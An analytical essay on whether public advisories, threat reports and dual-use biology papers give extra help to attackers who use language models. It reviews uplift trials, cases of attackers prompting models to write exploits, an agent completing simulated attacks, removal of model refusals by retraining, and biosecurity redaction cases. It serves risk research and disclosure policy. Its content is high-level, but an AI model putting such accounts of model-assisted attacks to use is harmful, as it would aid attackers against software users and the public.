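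Ninety-nine zero-days would be 70% of the 141 exploited flaws. In 2025, Google counted 90 zero-days among 127 exploited flaws, or 71%. By these figures, attackers used more zero-days and more n-days, but didn't shift towards n-days. However, the figures come from separate reports that may use different counting methods. Google may also have learned of some of August's zero-days only after the September study. If the study included 11 zero-days for August instead of 22, the zero-day share would be 62%, which would indicate a modest shift towards n-days.

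Models may be contributing to the zero-days too. In its May report, Google described a group of criminals who planned to use a zero-day against many targets at once. Google has high confidence that a model helped them find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was Gemini. The exploit had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Either way, the criminals had no public notice of the flaw to use.

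Ransomware gangs also seem to use private sources. VulnCheck found that many of the exploits they used were never public, so the gangs couldn't simply have downloaded them. But some gangs could have written these exploits from a public advisory or patch, which means the finding doesn't rule out help from publishers.

Together, the cases leave little doubt that some attackers give advisories, patches and public exploit code to models. Google also found that most of the hundreds of purported PHP2Shell exploits didn't work and were probably AI-generated, which fits this pattern, although curious researchers may have made many of them. It is much less clear how many successful attacks depended on combining public material with a model. To find out, investigators would have to establish what the attackers had read, whether a model used it, and whether the attackers could have succeeded anyway.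 They can sometimes answer the first two questions from an exposed server, but the third requires a controlled comparison, which real attacks don't provide.

### The missing evidence on threat reports

There is little direct evidence that attackers give models threat reports, and not just advisories and patches. The closest case in Google's February report involves APT41, a group linked to China, which repeatedly gave Gemini the public instruction pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples. This is similar to giving a model a threat report, except that the pages were written to teach readers to use the tools, and threat reports are written to help readers stop attacks.

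Attackers may rarely feed threat reports to models because they have little need to. An operator who wants to break into servers in bulk needs flaws that can still be exploited, and a four-page account of Grey Heron's habits supplies at most one. Experienced gangs already have their own methods. Models can also supply many common techniques without a report, as the AURORA experiment suggested. Beginners, who lack such knowledge, and impostors, who want to copy another group's particular habits, probably have the most to gain.

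Attackers may also be feeding public security material to models often without anyone noticing. APT45's thousands of repetitive prompts were conspicuous, but a single request to explain a threat report looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, and many defenders presumably make such requests every day. If an attacker runs the model on a private machine, no provider sees the request. Investigators might not detect the copying from the resulting malware either, since they could mistake a good copy for the original group's work.

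Google and Unit 42 are also more likely to see some attackers than others. Much of Google's reporting covers state groups, which have less need for tutorials, and exposed servers reveal mainly careless attackers. A beginner who tries to build something from a threat report and fails may never attack anyone, so no incident team would investigate. Servers like the one Unit 42 found are probably the best place to look for better evidence, because their files can show both the input and the output of an operator's models.

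## Do people with a model get further than people with public documents alone?

Investigators can seldom tell whether an attacker who used a model would have succeeded without it. A human uplift trial tests this directly. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Everyone attempts the same task, usually a safe substitute for something harmful, and graders who don't know who had the model score the results. The assignment is random because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or enthusiastic than people who don't.

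Anthropic compares its model with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative to get. People with and without the model can all read the public literature, so the difference between their results measures how much the model helps people who already have that literature. Some of that help comes from making public text easier to find, understand and apply.

Such a trial can't measure what the documents themselves contributed, but it does set an upper limit on how much more useful a model has made them. In the invented uplift table at the start, the model adds 24 percentage points for people with the report and 8 for people without it. The worrying figure is the 16-point difference between the two. An uplift trial would measure only the 24 points, and the difference can't be larger than that unless the model makes people without the report do worse.

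### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site ran the largest and longest in-person trial of this kind from June to August 2025 in Massachusetts. Its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* introduces the trial, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the full results. About four-fifths of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They worked in four-hour sessions, five days a week. The group with models could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 became available partway through.

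The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Models may have helped with growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, even though the researchers tested only for a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. Excluding the others can bias a randomized comparison, but 64 people remained in each group, so it probably had little effect here.

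People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without reached that stage. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who is ahead at one stage will usually be ahead at the next. Using a statistical model of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis, which they chose after the trial, gives about an 86% probability that models helped at all.

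### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

On the main measure, the model group's success rate was 21% lower than the internet group's, a difference of one person. If three more of the 77 people with models had finished, their rate would have been 38% higher than the internet group's.

The researchers put the ratio of the two success rates at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Suppose 1,000 novices tried the same tasks with the internet alone. At the trial's rate of 6.6%, about 66 would finish. Multiplying 66 by each end of the interval gives the range for 1,000 novices with models:

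- At the low end, 0.24 × 66 is about 16 people.
- At the high end, 2.62 × 66 is about 173 people.

The calculation is rough because the 6.6% is itself uncertain, but the trial's results are compatible with anything from models preventing three-quarters of the successes to models adding more than 100 successes per 1,000 people. A model seems unlikely to reduce a novice's chances that much, but the upper end is plausible. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference.

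The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 600 participants, by a standard calculation.

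However, the result is evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold rise in success. Even a rise of that size might not raise the danger fivefold. Forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the study with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

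### Much larger gains on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a clear effect on tasks people could do at a desk. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and programming skills, mostly did one longer coding or design task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and their models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

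Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, and even the lower end is a large effect. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Experts with the internet but no model scored 22%, though they had at most half an hour per question.

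These results depend heavily on the ten novices who took the written tests. Each person worked both with and without a model, which helps cancel out differences in ability, but ten people is a small sample no matter how many questions each one answers.

Models did not help on one of the eight sets of tasks, the one most like the situation a publisher has to consider. The researchers gave everyone the published paper on which this set was based. People scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that, because people had the paper, they had to interpret literature rather than search for it. If so, much of the models' benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right source or supplying what it contained, and a model has less to add once someone has the right document.

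That would be reassuring about threat reports, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help. The researchers also didn't give the models the paper, whereas an attacker with a threat report would start by giving it to the model. Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so we can't tell how much it helped either group.

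### The developers' own trials

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial at only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

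Anthropic has since run trials with more skilled people. It describes one in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model and its safety tests. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a virus. Other scientists had already published how to do it. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

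| Model | Plans from | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. The comparison between models is less certain. People with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, who could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The newer model is unlikely to have been worse, so the difference could come from chance or the schedule. The improvement with Mythos Preview was larger, at 2.3 failures, but it calls for some of the same caution because it comes from comparing 12 people with ten.

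No participant produced a plan that would have worked. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable, and the best group's average was far above that. The trial does show better plans, which would have left an expert with fewer mistakes to correct. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect plan would be difficult to carry out.

In June, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. It reports "significant uplift" but gives no scores for either group, so "significant" may not mean statistically significant. With only three controls, the result could be statistically significant only if the two groups' scores barely overlapped. If the model made no difference, the seven chemists who had it would take the top seven places by chance once in 120 trials on average.

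Some exercises that developers call uplift trials have no control group. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of their work, but this was their opinion, and the exercise didn't measure how they would have done without the model. Experts also disagree about how much models help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that two of three chemists judged the next version comparable to consulting a knowledgeable expert, while the third rated it zero.

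Anthropic has also tested whether models let generalists match specialists, using the harmless task of protecting a crop from an imaginary disease. With Mythos 5, two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic's conclusion that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise is plausible, but every team used a model, so the exercise didn't measure how large the gap would have been without one.

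More capable models won't necessarily bring more results from controlled trials. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because those trials are unlikely to change its view of the risk.

### Why a good plan may fail at the bench

The laboratory trial and the written study used several of the same models, but only the written study found a clear effect. One reason is that success in the laboratory requires carrying out a plan as well as writing one. Suppose 20% of novices can write a workable plan with the internet and 60% can with a model, and that one in ten people with a workable plan can carry it out (all three figures are invented). The model then raises the share who can write a workable plan by 40 percentage points, but raises the share who succeed in the laboratory by only 4, from 2% to 6%. A trial with 153 people would probably miss a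 difference that small.

This can't be the whole explanation. Success still triples in the example, but the upper limit of the laboratory trial's interval is 2.62, so its data don't fit a tripling well.

The internet group may have needed less help than the written tests suggest. They had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and they could watch videos. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because watching someone do a delicate job teaches things that a written answer can't.

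Novices may also have been poor at getting help from the models. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, but a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and decide what to ask. The novice may also not recognise a bad answer. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. About 40% of them never showed a model a picture of their work, and those who used models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

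People with models seem to have noticed the limits. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to give similar novices the same task both as a written plan and as hands-on lab work, which neither study did.

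### Attacks that end in code

Software attacks don't require lab work. If a model writes code that works, the person running it doesn't need manual skill, so results in cybersecurity might be closer to the gains seen on written tasks. Very few trials have tested this.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early test with 62 volunteers from Meta, half of them experts in offensive security. They spent an hour on a hacking exercise with a search engine, then another hour with the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B. Because everyone used the model second, any improvement could have come from practice in the first hour, and tiredness could have hidden a real benefit. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an AI hacking tool for almost a year and compared the results with those of 29 earlier contest entrants. This may be a good way to study how someone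 learns, but we can't generalize from one person to other novices.

The best evidence is still the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them using models such as GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had eight hours for the challenges. Most of the effects on completing a whole attack could have been due to chance, because the sample was small. If about half of the participants had succeeded, a comparison of all 157 would have had a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points either way. The margin would have been wider for novices, who were only some of the participants.

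Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which resembles the early progress in the laboratory trial. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. In both trials, the 2025 models seem to have been better at getting beginners started than at helping them finish.

Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with models got at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The laboratory trial ran with the filters off, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

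The RAND result was out of date by the time it was published. A month earlier, in April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which solved all of them. A person had to step in only when a process stalled. In one case a model built on progress another model had already made on the target, so some solutions may have been easier than they would have been from a fresh start. Even so, Claude Code solved the harder challenges, which people with chatbots had almost never completed.

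The models had improved, but the person's role had also changed. Someone using a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the commands and describe what went wrong, while an agent does all of this itself. The written biology study also suggests that the person can hold the model back, since models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The attacker may be the weakest part of the process, and can hand the whole task to an agent if it happens entirely on a computer. A novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand. A disappointing result with a 2025 chatbot is therefore much less reassuring about software attacks than about biology.

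Researchers in either field struggle to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the laboratory trial's organisers reports that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The organiser suggests running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker automated tests can be trusted.

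### Volunteers and determined attackers

The people in these trials also differ from attackers in ways that could make the results too low or too high. The laboratory volunteers received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, but 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. The rules barred them from studying at home or asking anyone for help. A determined attacker would face none of these limits and could spend months learning to use a model well. METR cites this kind of slow learning as a reason trials may underestimate what models make possible.

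On the other hand, the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials. They didn't have to obtain anything in secret, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks and let people work on them separately. RAND's volunteers attacked systems that nobody was defending. These conditions probably raised success rates in both groups, so they don't show whether the trials overstate or understate what a model adds. A model might help a real attacker more because there are more problems to solve, or less because it can't remove the remaining obstacles.

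None of the cybersecurity trials gave a published threat report to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers could first test a model alone, with and without the report, because that is cheaper. They could then repeat the test with a few novices directing an agent to see whether having a person involved changes the result.

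## What has biology withheld from publication, and did it help?

The biology trials tested what people could do with documents that were already public. Since 2011, biologists, journal editors and governments have also argued over whether to publish certain findings. They have tried removing details, publishing everything, and giving the details only to people who apply for them. Security publishers have much the same options.

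In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist, because the benefits of information may be so much larger than its harms.

He distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details, and sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, since an adversary with many options saves time by learning which are promising.

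In software, exploit code is a data hazard. The private hint that something was coming in PHP was closer to an attention hazard, because it led Chainguard's team to the right program without giving any technical details. Redaction removes data but usually leaves the idea, and may draw more attention to that idea. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable.

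### Bird flu and the missing middle option

In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in the United States had each produced a form that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

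The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members thought the world needed to know such a virus was possible, so that governments could prepare in case one arose naturally. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their explanation, in which they call the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the journals held the papers back. Officials said they were working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

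No working system for sharing the redacted details was ever set up. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers and agreed that redaction wasn't viable. Some pointed out that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details, because the methods weren't new. Nobody had settled who would decide on access, how to get the details to laboratories around the world, or how to keep them confidential afterwards.

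The law made selective sharing even harder. Export controls restrict sending weapons-related technology abroad but normally exempt basic research. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the exemption applies only while researchers share their results openly. The two groups lost it when they agreed to limit access. Foreign experts at the board's next meeting could read the papers only under special licences and only on printed copies, which they had to return. Board member Michael Imperiale said officials had told the board that a system for sharing with only some people wouldn't be possible.

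The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority believed that the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, and that the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information, and might cooperate less. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit from it soon. Both sides wanted a system of controlled access for future cases.

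The reversal doesn't show that the first recommendation was wrong, because by then the researchers had changed the papers, the board had heard new information, some of it classified, and the option it had originally preferred was no longer available. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, charged in a leaked letter that officials had picked the meeting's agenda and speakers to get the board to change its mind, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP.

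The 12 to 6 vote may be the most useful part of the record for other publishers. Eighteen experts read the same paper and attended the same briefings, but disagreed about whether the paper would directly help someone do harm. A security firm that asks one analyst to decide whether a report is safe to publish shouldn't expect a very reliable answer.

The journals published the two papers in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. The attempt at redaction had delayed the details by about half a year, which gave the authors time to clarify their work and the government time to issue a policy on overseeing such research. But in the end everyone could read the methods, and after months of international argument, anyone interested knew which two papers to look for.

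### The toxin that turned out to have an antidote

In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found it in a sample from a sick baby and reported that the available antitoxins didn't work against it. The papers left out the toxin's genetic sequence. The team had proposed the omission, and the journal's deputy editor said the data "wouldn't be withheld forever", according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

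In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013), Casadevall, Enquist, Imperiale, Osterholm and two colleagues praised the decision to withhold the sequence and said they knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had redacted data for security reasons. They also asked how responsible scientists would get the sequence, who would count as responsible, and when the secrecy would end.

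NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that botulinum researchers in Germany and Wisconsin had asked Arnon for the sequence or the bacterial strain and got neither, so they couldn't check whether the toxin was new. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. California's health department had told the press that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld, but later admitted this was untrue. George Korch, a federal health official, confirmed in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014) that the government had not recommended withholding it.

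Arnon's reluctance to hand over the strain delayed government scientists who wanted to use it to test antitoxins. The redaction didn't cause that delay, because a strain is a living sample, which no journal article could have contained. But redacting the sequence did cause other problems. Andreas Rummel, the German researcher, said even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson in Wisconsin said he could have used the sequence to make the toxin and study it properly.

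The withholding ended because researchers at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin showed that a licensed antitoxin blocked the toxin completely, which suggested that it wasn't a new type after all. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration knew of the early results when they published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers. The CDC's Susan Maslanka told CIDRAP that the California team may have used a less potent antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

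Arnon's caution was reasonable if no antitoxin worked. An outside reviewer of the original paper had agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, and suggested publishing it after a year or two, when scientists had developed countermeasures. This closely resembles coordinated disclosure in software, with an antitoxin in place of a patch. But an effective antitoxin already existed, and the secrecy made that harder to discover.

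Paul Keim, a former chair of the advisory board, thought the journal was right to redact the papers but that the sequence should have been shared confidentially with other researchers. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that publishers could set a date for its release. Because Arnon's team kept the original sequence private, other scientists had to work it out again.

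### Horsepox, published in full

In January 2018, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, David Evans and a colleague describing how they built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect humans, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Only two laboratories officially keep the smallpox virus. A company paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Michigan Public (2018) reported that the group told the world about the virus only after making it.

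The publisher asked its committee on dual-use research (research that people could use for good or harm) to review the paper, and the committee unanimously supported publication. It said the study relied on known methods, provided no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus", and might lead to better vaccines. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) disputes all of this. It points out that the researchers had solved several new problems, and that Evans had told the WHO that the work showed someone could do the same with smallpox. The US government also had a safer vaccine already and no interest in paying for another.

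In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that the greatest danger was the information, which ordinary laboratory safety reviews don't consider. He also thought the researchers could have tested their vaccine without publishing how they made the virus. They may not have needed to make it, since the CDC said it would have shared its own horsepox strain. Some virologists considered the researchers' paper only a minor advance, but Inglesby replied that it was still unwise to put the full procedure in one document. That point applies to threat reports too, because a report can save an attacker work by collecting details already public in many places.

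In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) answered that talented scientists could already get this knowledge from earlier papers. The work still required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have, and published methods always leave out things experts know. They had obtained their university's approval and a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper. They argued that attempts to hold back technology have always failed, so governments should instead control its products, such as the smallpox virus.

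Noyce and Evans are probably right that the best specialists didn't need the paper and that beginners couldn't use it. But they say little about trained scientists who lack this particular experience. Inglesby quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist, as saying the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". Language models might enlarge this middle group by explaining what experts leave out, although the laboratory trial with 2025 models found no clear sign that they could enable novices to complete the practical work.

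The news coverage may have mattered as much as the paper. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, noted that people in the field already knew such viruses could be made, since others had assembled much larger genomes. Most people wouldn't have made the connection until journalists explained it. Esvelt gave no references when he mentioned dangerous material that was already public, because he believes each citation makes it a little easier to find. Leaving out citations probably achieves less now that a model can search the literature by itself.

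No publicly known attack has used the bird flu or horsepox papers. This is very weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because biological attacks are so rare that we would expect none in this period even if the papers had doubled the risk. Nobody can tell whether keeping the toxin sequence secret for 14 months prevented any harm, either. The harms of withholding, such as delayed tests and frustrated researchers, are much easier to see, so anyone who judges these decisions only by their visible results will tend to favour publication.

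### A third party that checks applicants

In October 2025, the journal *Science* tried the arrangement the bird flu board had wanted in 2011 with Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers used AI tools to redesign known toxins and other proteins of concern, then sent the designs to four developers of screening software. The software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers patched it, each version missed only a few percent, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). These were computer studies, so they don't show how many of the designs would work as toxins.

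The researchers borrowed their procedure from software security. They treated the weakness as a zero-day and told the companies and some policymakers in confidence. They published about two years after the project began, once the patches were in wide use. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the company's chief scientific officer, says the researchers also consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations about what to publish. Some of those consulted wanted full openness so that others could check and extend the work, and some wanted restraint.

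*Science* published the paper without the most sensitive data and code, which went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers who want access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. IBBIS can release it publicly if the danger passes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme going, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

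This answers most of the questions that Casadevall and colleagues asked in 2013. Somebody other than the authors decides who gets the data, an arrangement that might have prevented the dispute over the botulinum toxin. IBBIS has some conflict of interest because it has developed its own screening tool, but that seems a much smaller conflict than letting scientists choose which of their rivals may check their work. Microsoft's account doesn't mention export controls, which were a major reason selective sharing failed in 2012.

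It is harder to judge how well the scheme works in practice, because Microsoft describes the rules but doesn't say how many people have applied, how many the committee has approved or how long applicants waited. If a laboratory has to wait six months for data that could improve its screening software, the scheme has repeated part of the botulinum problem. It would also help to know whether anyone has reproduced the results using the restricted data.

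The timing was also unusually favorable in this case, because the weakness was in software that the developers could patch before anyone published. However, a patch protects only the companies that use it, and Esvelt estimated in 2018 that about 20% of the market did no screening at all. A few percent of the designs still get past the patched software, which is another reason to keep the full set private.

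Proposals from 2026 would create a general system for grading biological data by risk, so researchers wouldn't have to invent one for each paper. The bird flu vote suggests that experts will disagree about the grades. The three experts who graded software exploits for Saebo and colleagues also disagreed, but they agreed much more often on whether an exploit belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale. A system with two or three broad grades may therefore be more reliable than one with many narrow grades.

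Any such system also has to assign grades before publication. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* describes a review by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that graded AI tools for biology rather than data. Eight of the 13 tools in its high-risk group were open source. A high grade is still a useful warning about those eight, but their developers can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

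### Keeping the text out of the model

Model developers can also leave dangerous text out of training data, even when the text is public. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes doing this for open-weight models by filtering out text about dangerous areas of biology, and presents the method as a safeguard that is hard to remove. Anyone who downloads an ordinary model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the knowledge is still there. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model first.

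But the researchers also found that a filtered model could still use such text when somebody supplied it. This severely limits filtering's effect on public documents, because anyone who has a document can paste it into the request, and a model with a search tool may find it on its own. Filtering works best when the knowledge is hard to find or scattered across many sources, and when users don't know what to look for.

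Filtering could even increase the uplift from a public report. In the invented figures at the start, attackers with a model but no report succeed 10% of the time. Suppose a filter reduces this to 4%:

| | Without the report | With the report | Added by the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Filtered model that uses the report equally well | 4% | 30% | 26 points |
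| Filtered model that uses the report less well | 4% | 18% | 14 points |

The filter never helps the attacker in this example. But in the second row, it makes the attacker more dependent on the report, so the publisher's decision matters more. The third row is also possible, because a model that lacks the background knowledge may misunderstand a specialised text. Publishers would need to know which row better fits their subject.

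Something like this experiment has already happened by accident in software, because a model's training data can't include flaws that became public after the data ended. The effect is similar to filtering out the advisories for those flaws. GPT-4 still exploited most such flaws in Fang and colleagues' test, because its training data covered a lot about hacking in general and the advisory supplied the missing details. To prevent this, a developer would have to filter out most of that general material too, which would also make the model much less useful for finding and repairing flaws.

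### What carries over to software

The clearest difference between computer security and biology is that software flaws can be patched. Once users install the patch, a notice about the flaw loses most of its danger, whereas a biological finding can stay dangerous for decades. Smallpox has a vaccine, but routine vaccination stopped after the disease disappeared, so the population is more vulnerable now than it was in 1980.

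This makes a short delay much more valuable in software. Suppose users need two months to install a patch, and a biological finding stays dangerous for 30 years (both figures are invented). Withholding the details of the software flaw for the first month after the patch comes out would cover half of the dangerous period, while withholding the biological details for a month would cover about 0.3%. In biology, a delay helps mainly if somebody uses it to develop a countermeasure. The software figure assumes that attackers can't get the same details from the patch, which is often untrue for open-source programs.

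Biological information is also much harder to act on. Someone with the horsepox paper would still need a laboratory, materials and years of training, while Choi and colleagues' system turned a threat report into working commands for about 35 cents. Very few people can therefore use a dangerous biology paper, but any one of them might cause a catastrophe, while most of the many attackers who can use a software notice will do far less damage. A biosecurity board can reasonably withhold a paper because of a tiny chance of misuse, but security firms that applied the same standard would publish almost nothing.

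Software publishers can learn from their decisions more easily than biologists can, because they can observe many attacks. If several vendors delayed publishing technical details by different amounts, researchers could compare what happened to each vendor's customers. Biologists can't make this kind of comparison because there have been almost no biological attacks.

Inglesby and Esvelt both conclude that the best time to consider the danger is before the experiment. That advice works badly for software flaws, which are already in the product whether or not anyone studies them. If Calif had decided that PHP was too dangerous to audit, millions of websites would have kept the flaw, and an attacker might have found it first. The advice makes more sense for the later decision of whether to turn a known flaw into a polished exploit.

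The practical lessons about withholding apply better to security. The bird flu and botulinum cases both went wrong because nobody had arranged for legitimate researchers to get the missing details. A security firm that plans to redact a report should first decide who may have the full version, who will vet those people and when the restriction will end. It should also ask whether a competent reader could fill in the gaps. In 2012 the WHO's experts thought scientists could do so for the bird flu papers, and a security firm now also has to consider readers who use a language model.

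Inglesby's warning that a controversial paper needs only one willing journal also applies to security firms. If two companies redact their accounts of Grey Heron, the imaginary gang from earlier, and a third publishes everything, attackers will read the third. Biology's journals and funders couldn't agree on horsepox even though there are relatively few of them, whereas anyone can publish a security report on a blog.

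Tiered access is also harder when many people need the information. The details of the bird flu work were useful mainly to specialist laboratories, and officials still couldn't find a way to reach them all. A warning about ClinicDesk has to reach every dental practice that uses the program, and no committee could vet every practice before the attackers found out. The firm could still tell everyone which version to install while restricting a working exploit to the few specialists who may need it for testing.

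## What do security publishers leave out, delay or restrict?

Security publishers already withhold a good deal of information to protect victims, keep investigations quiet or give users time to install a patch. Most of these practices are older than language models. Only some were meant to make attacks harder to build, so a firm that follows them can't assume it has addressed the risk from attackers who use models.

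### Labels, missing code and trial runs

Many threat reports carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of sharing rules that FIRST, the association of incident response teams, maintains. The sender picks the label:

| Label | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
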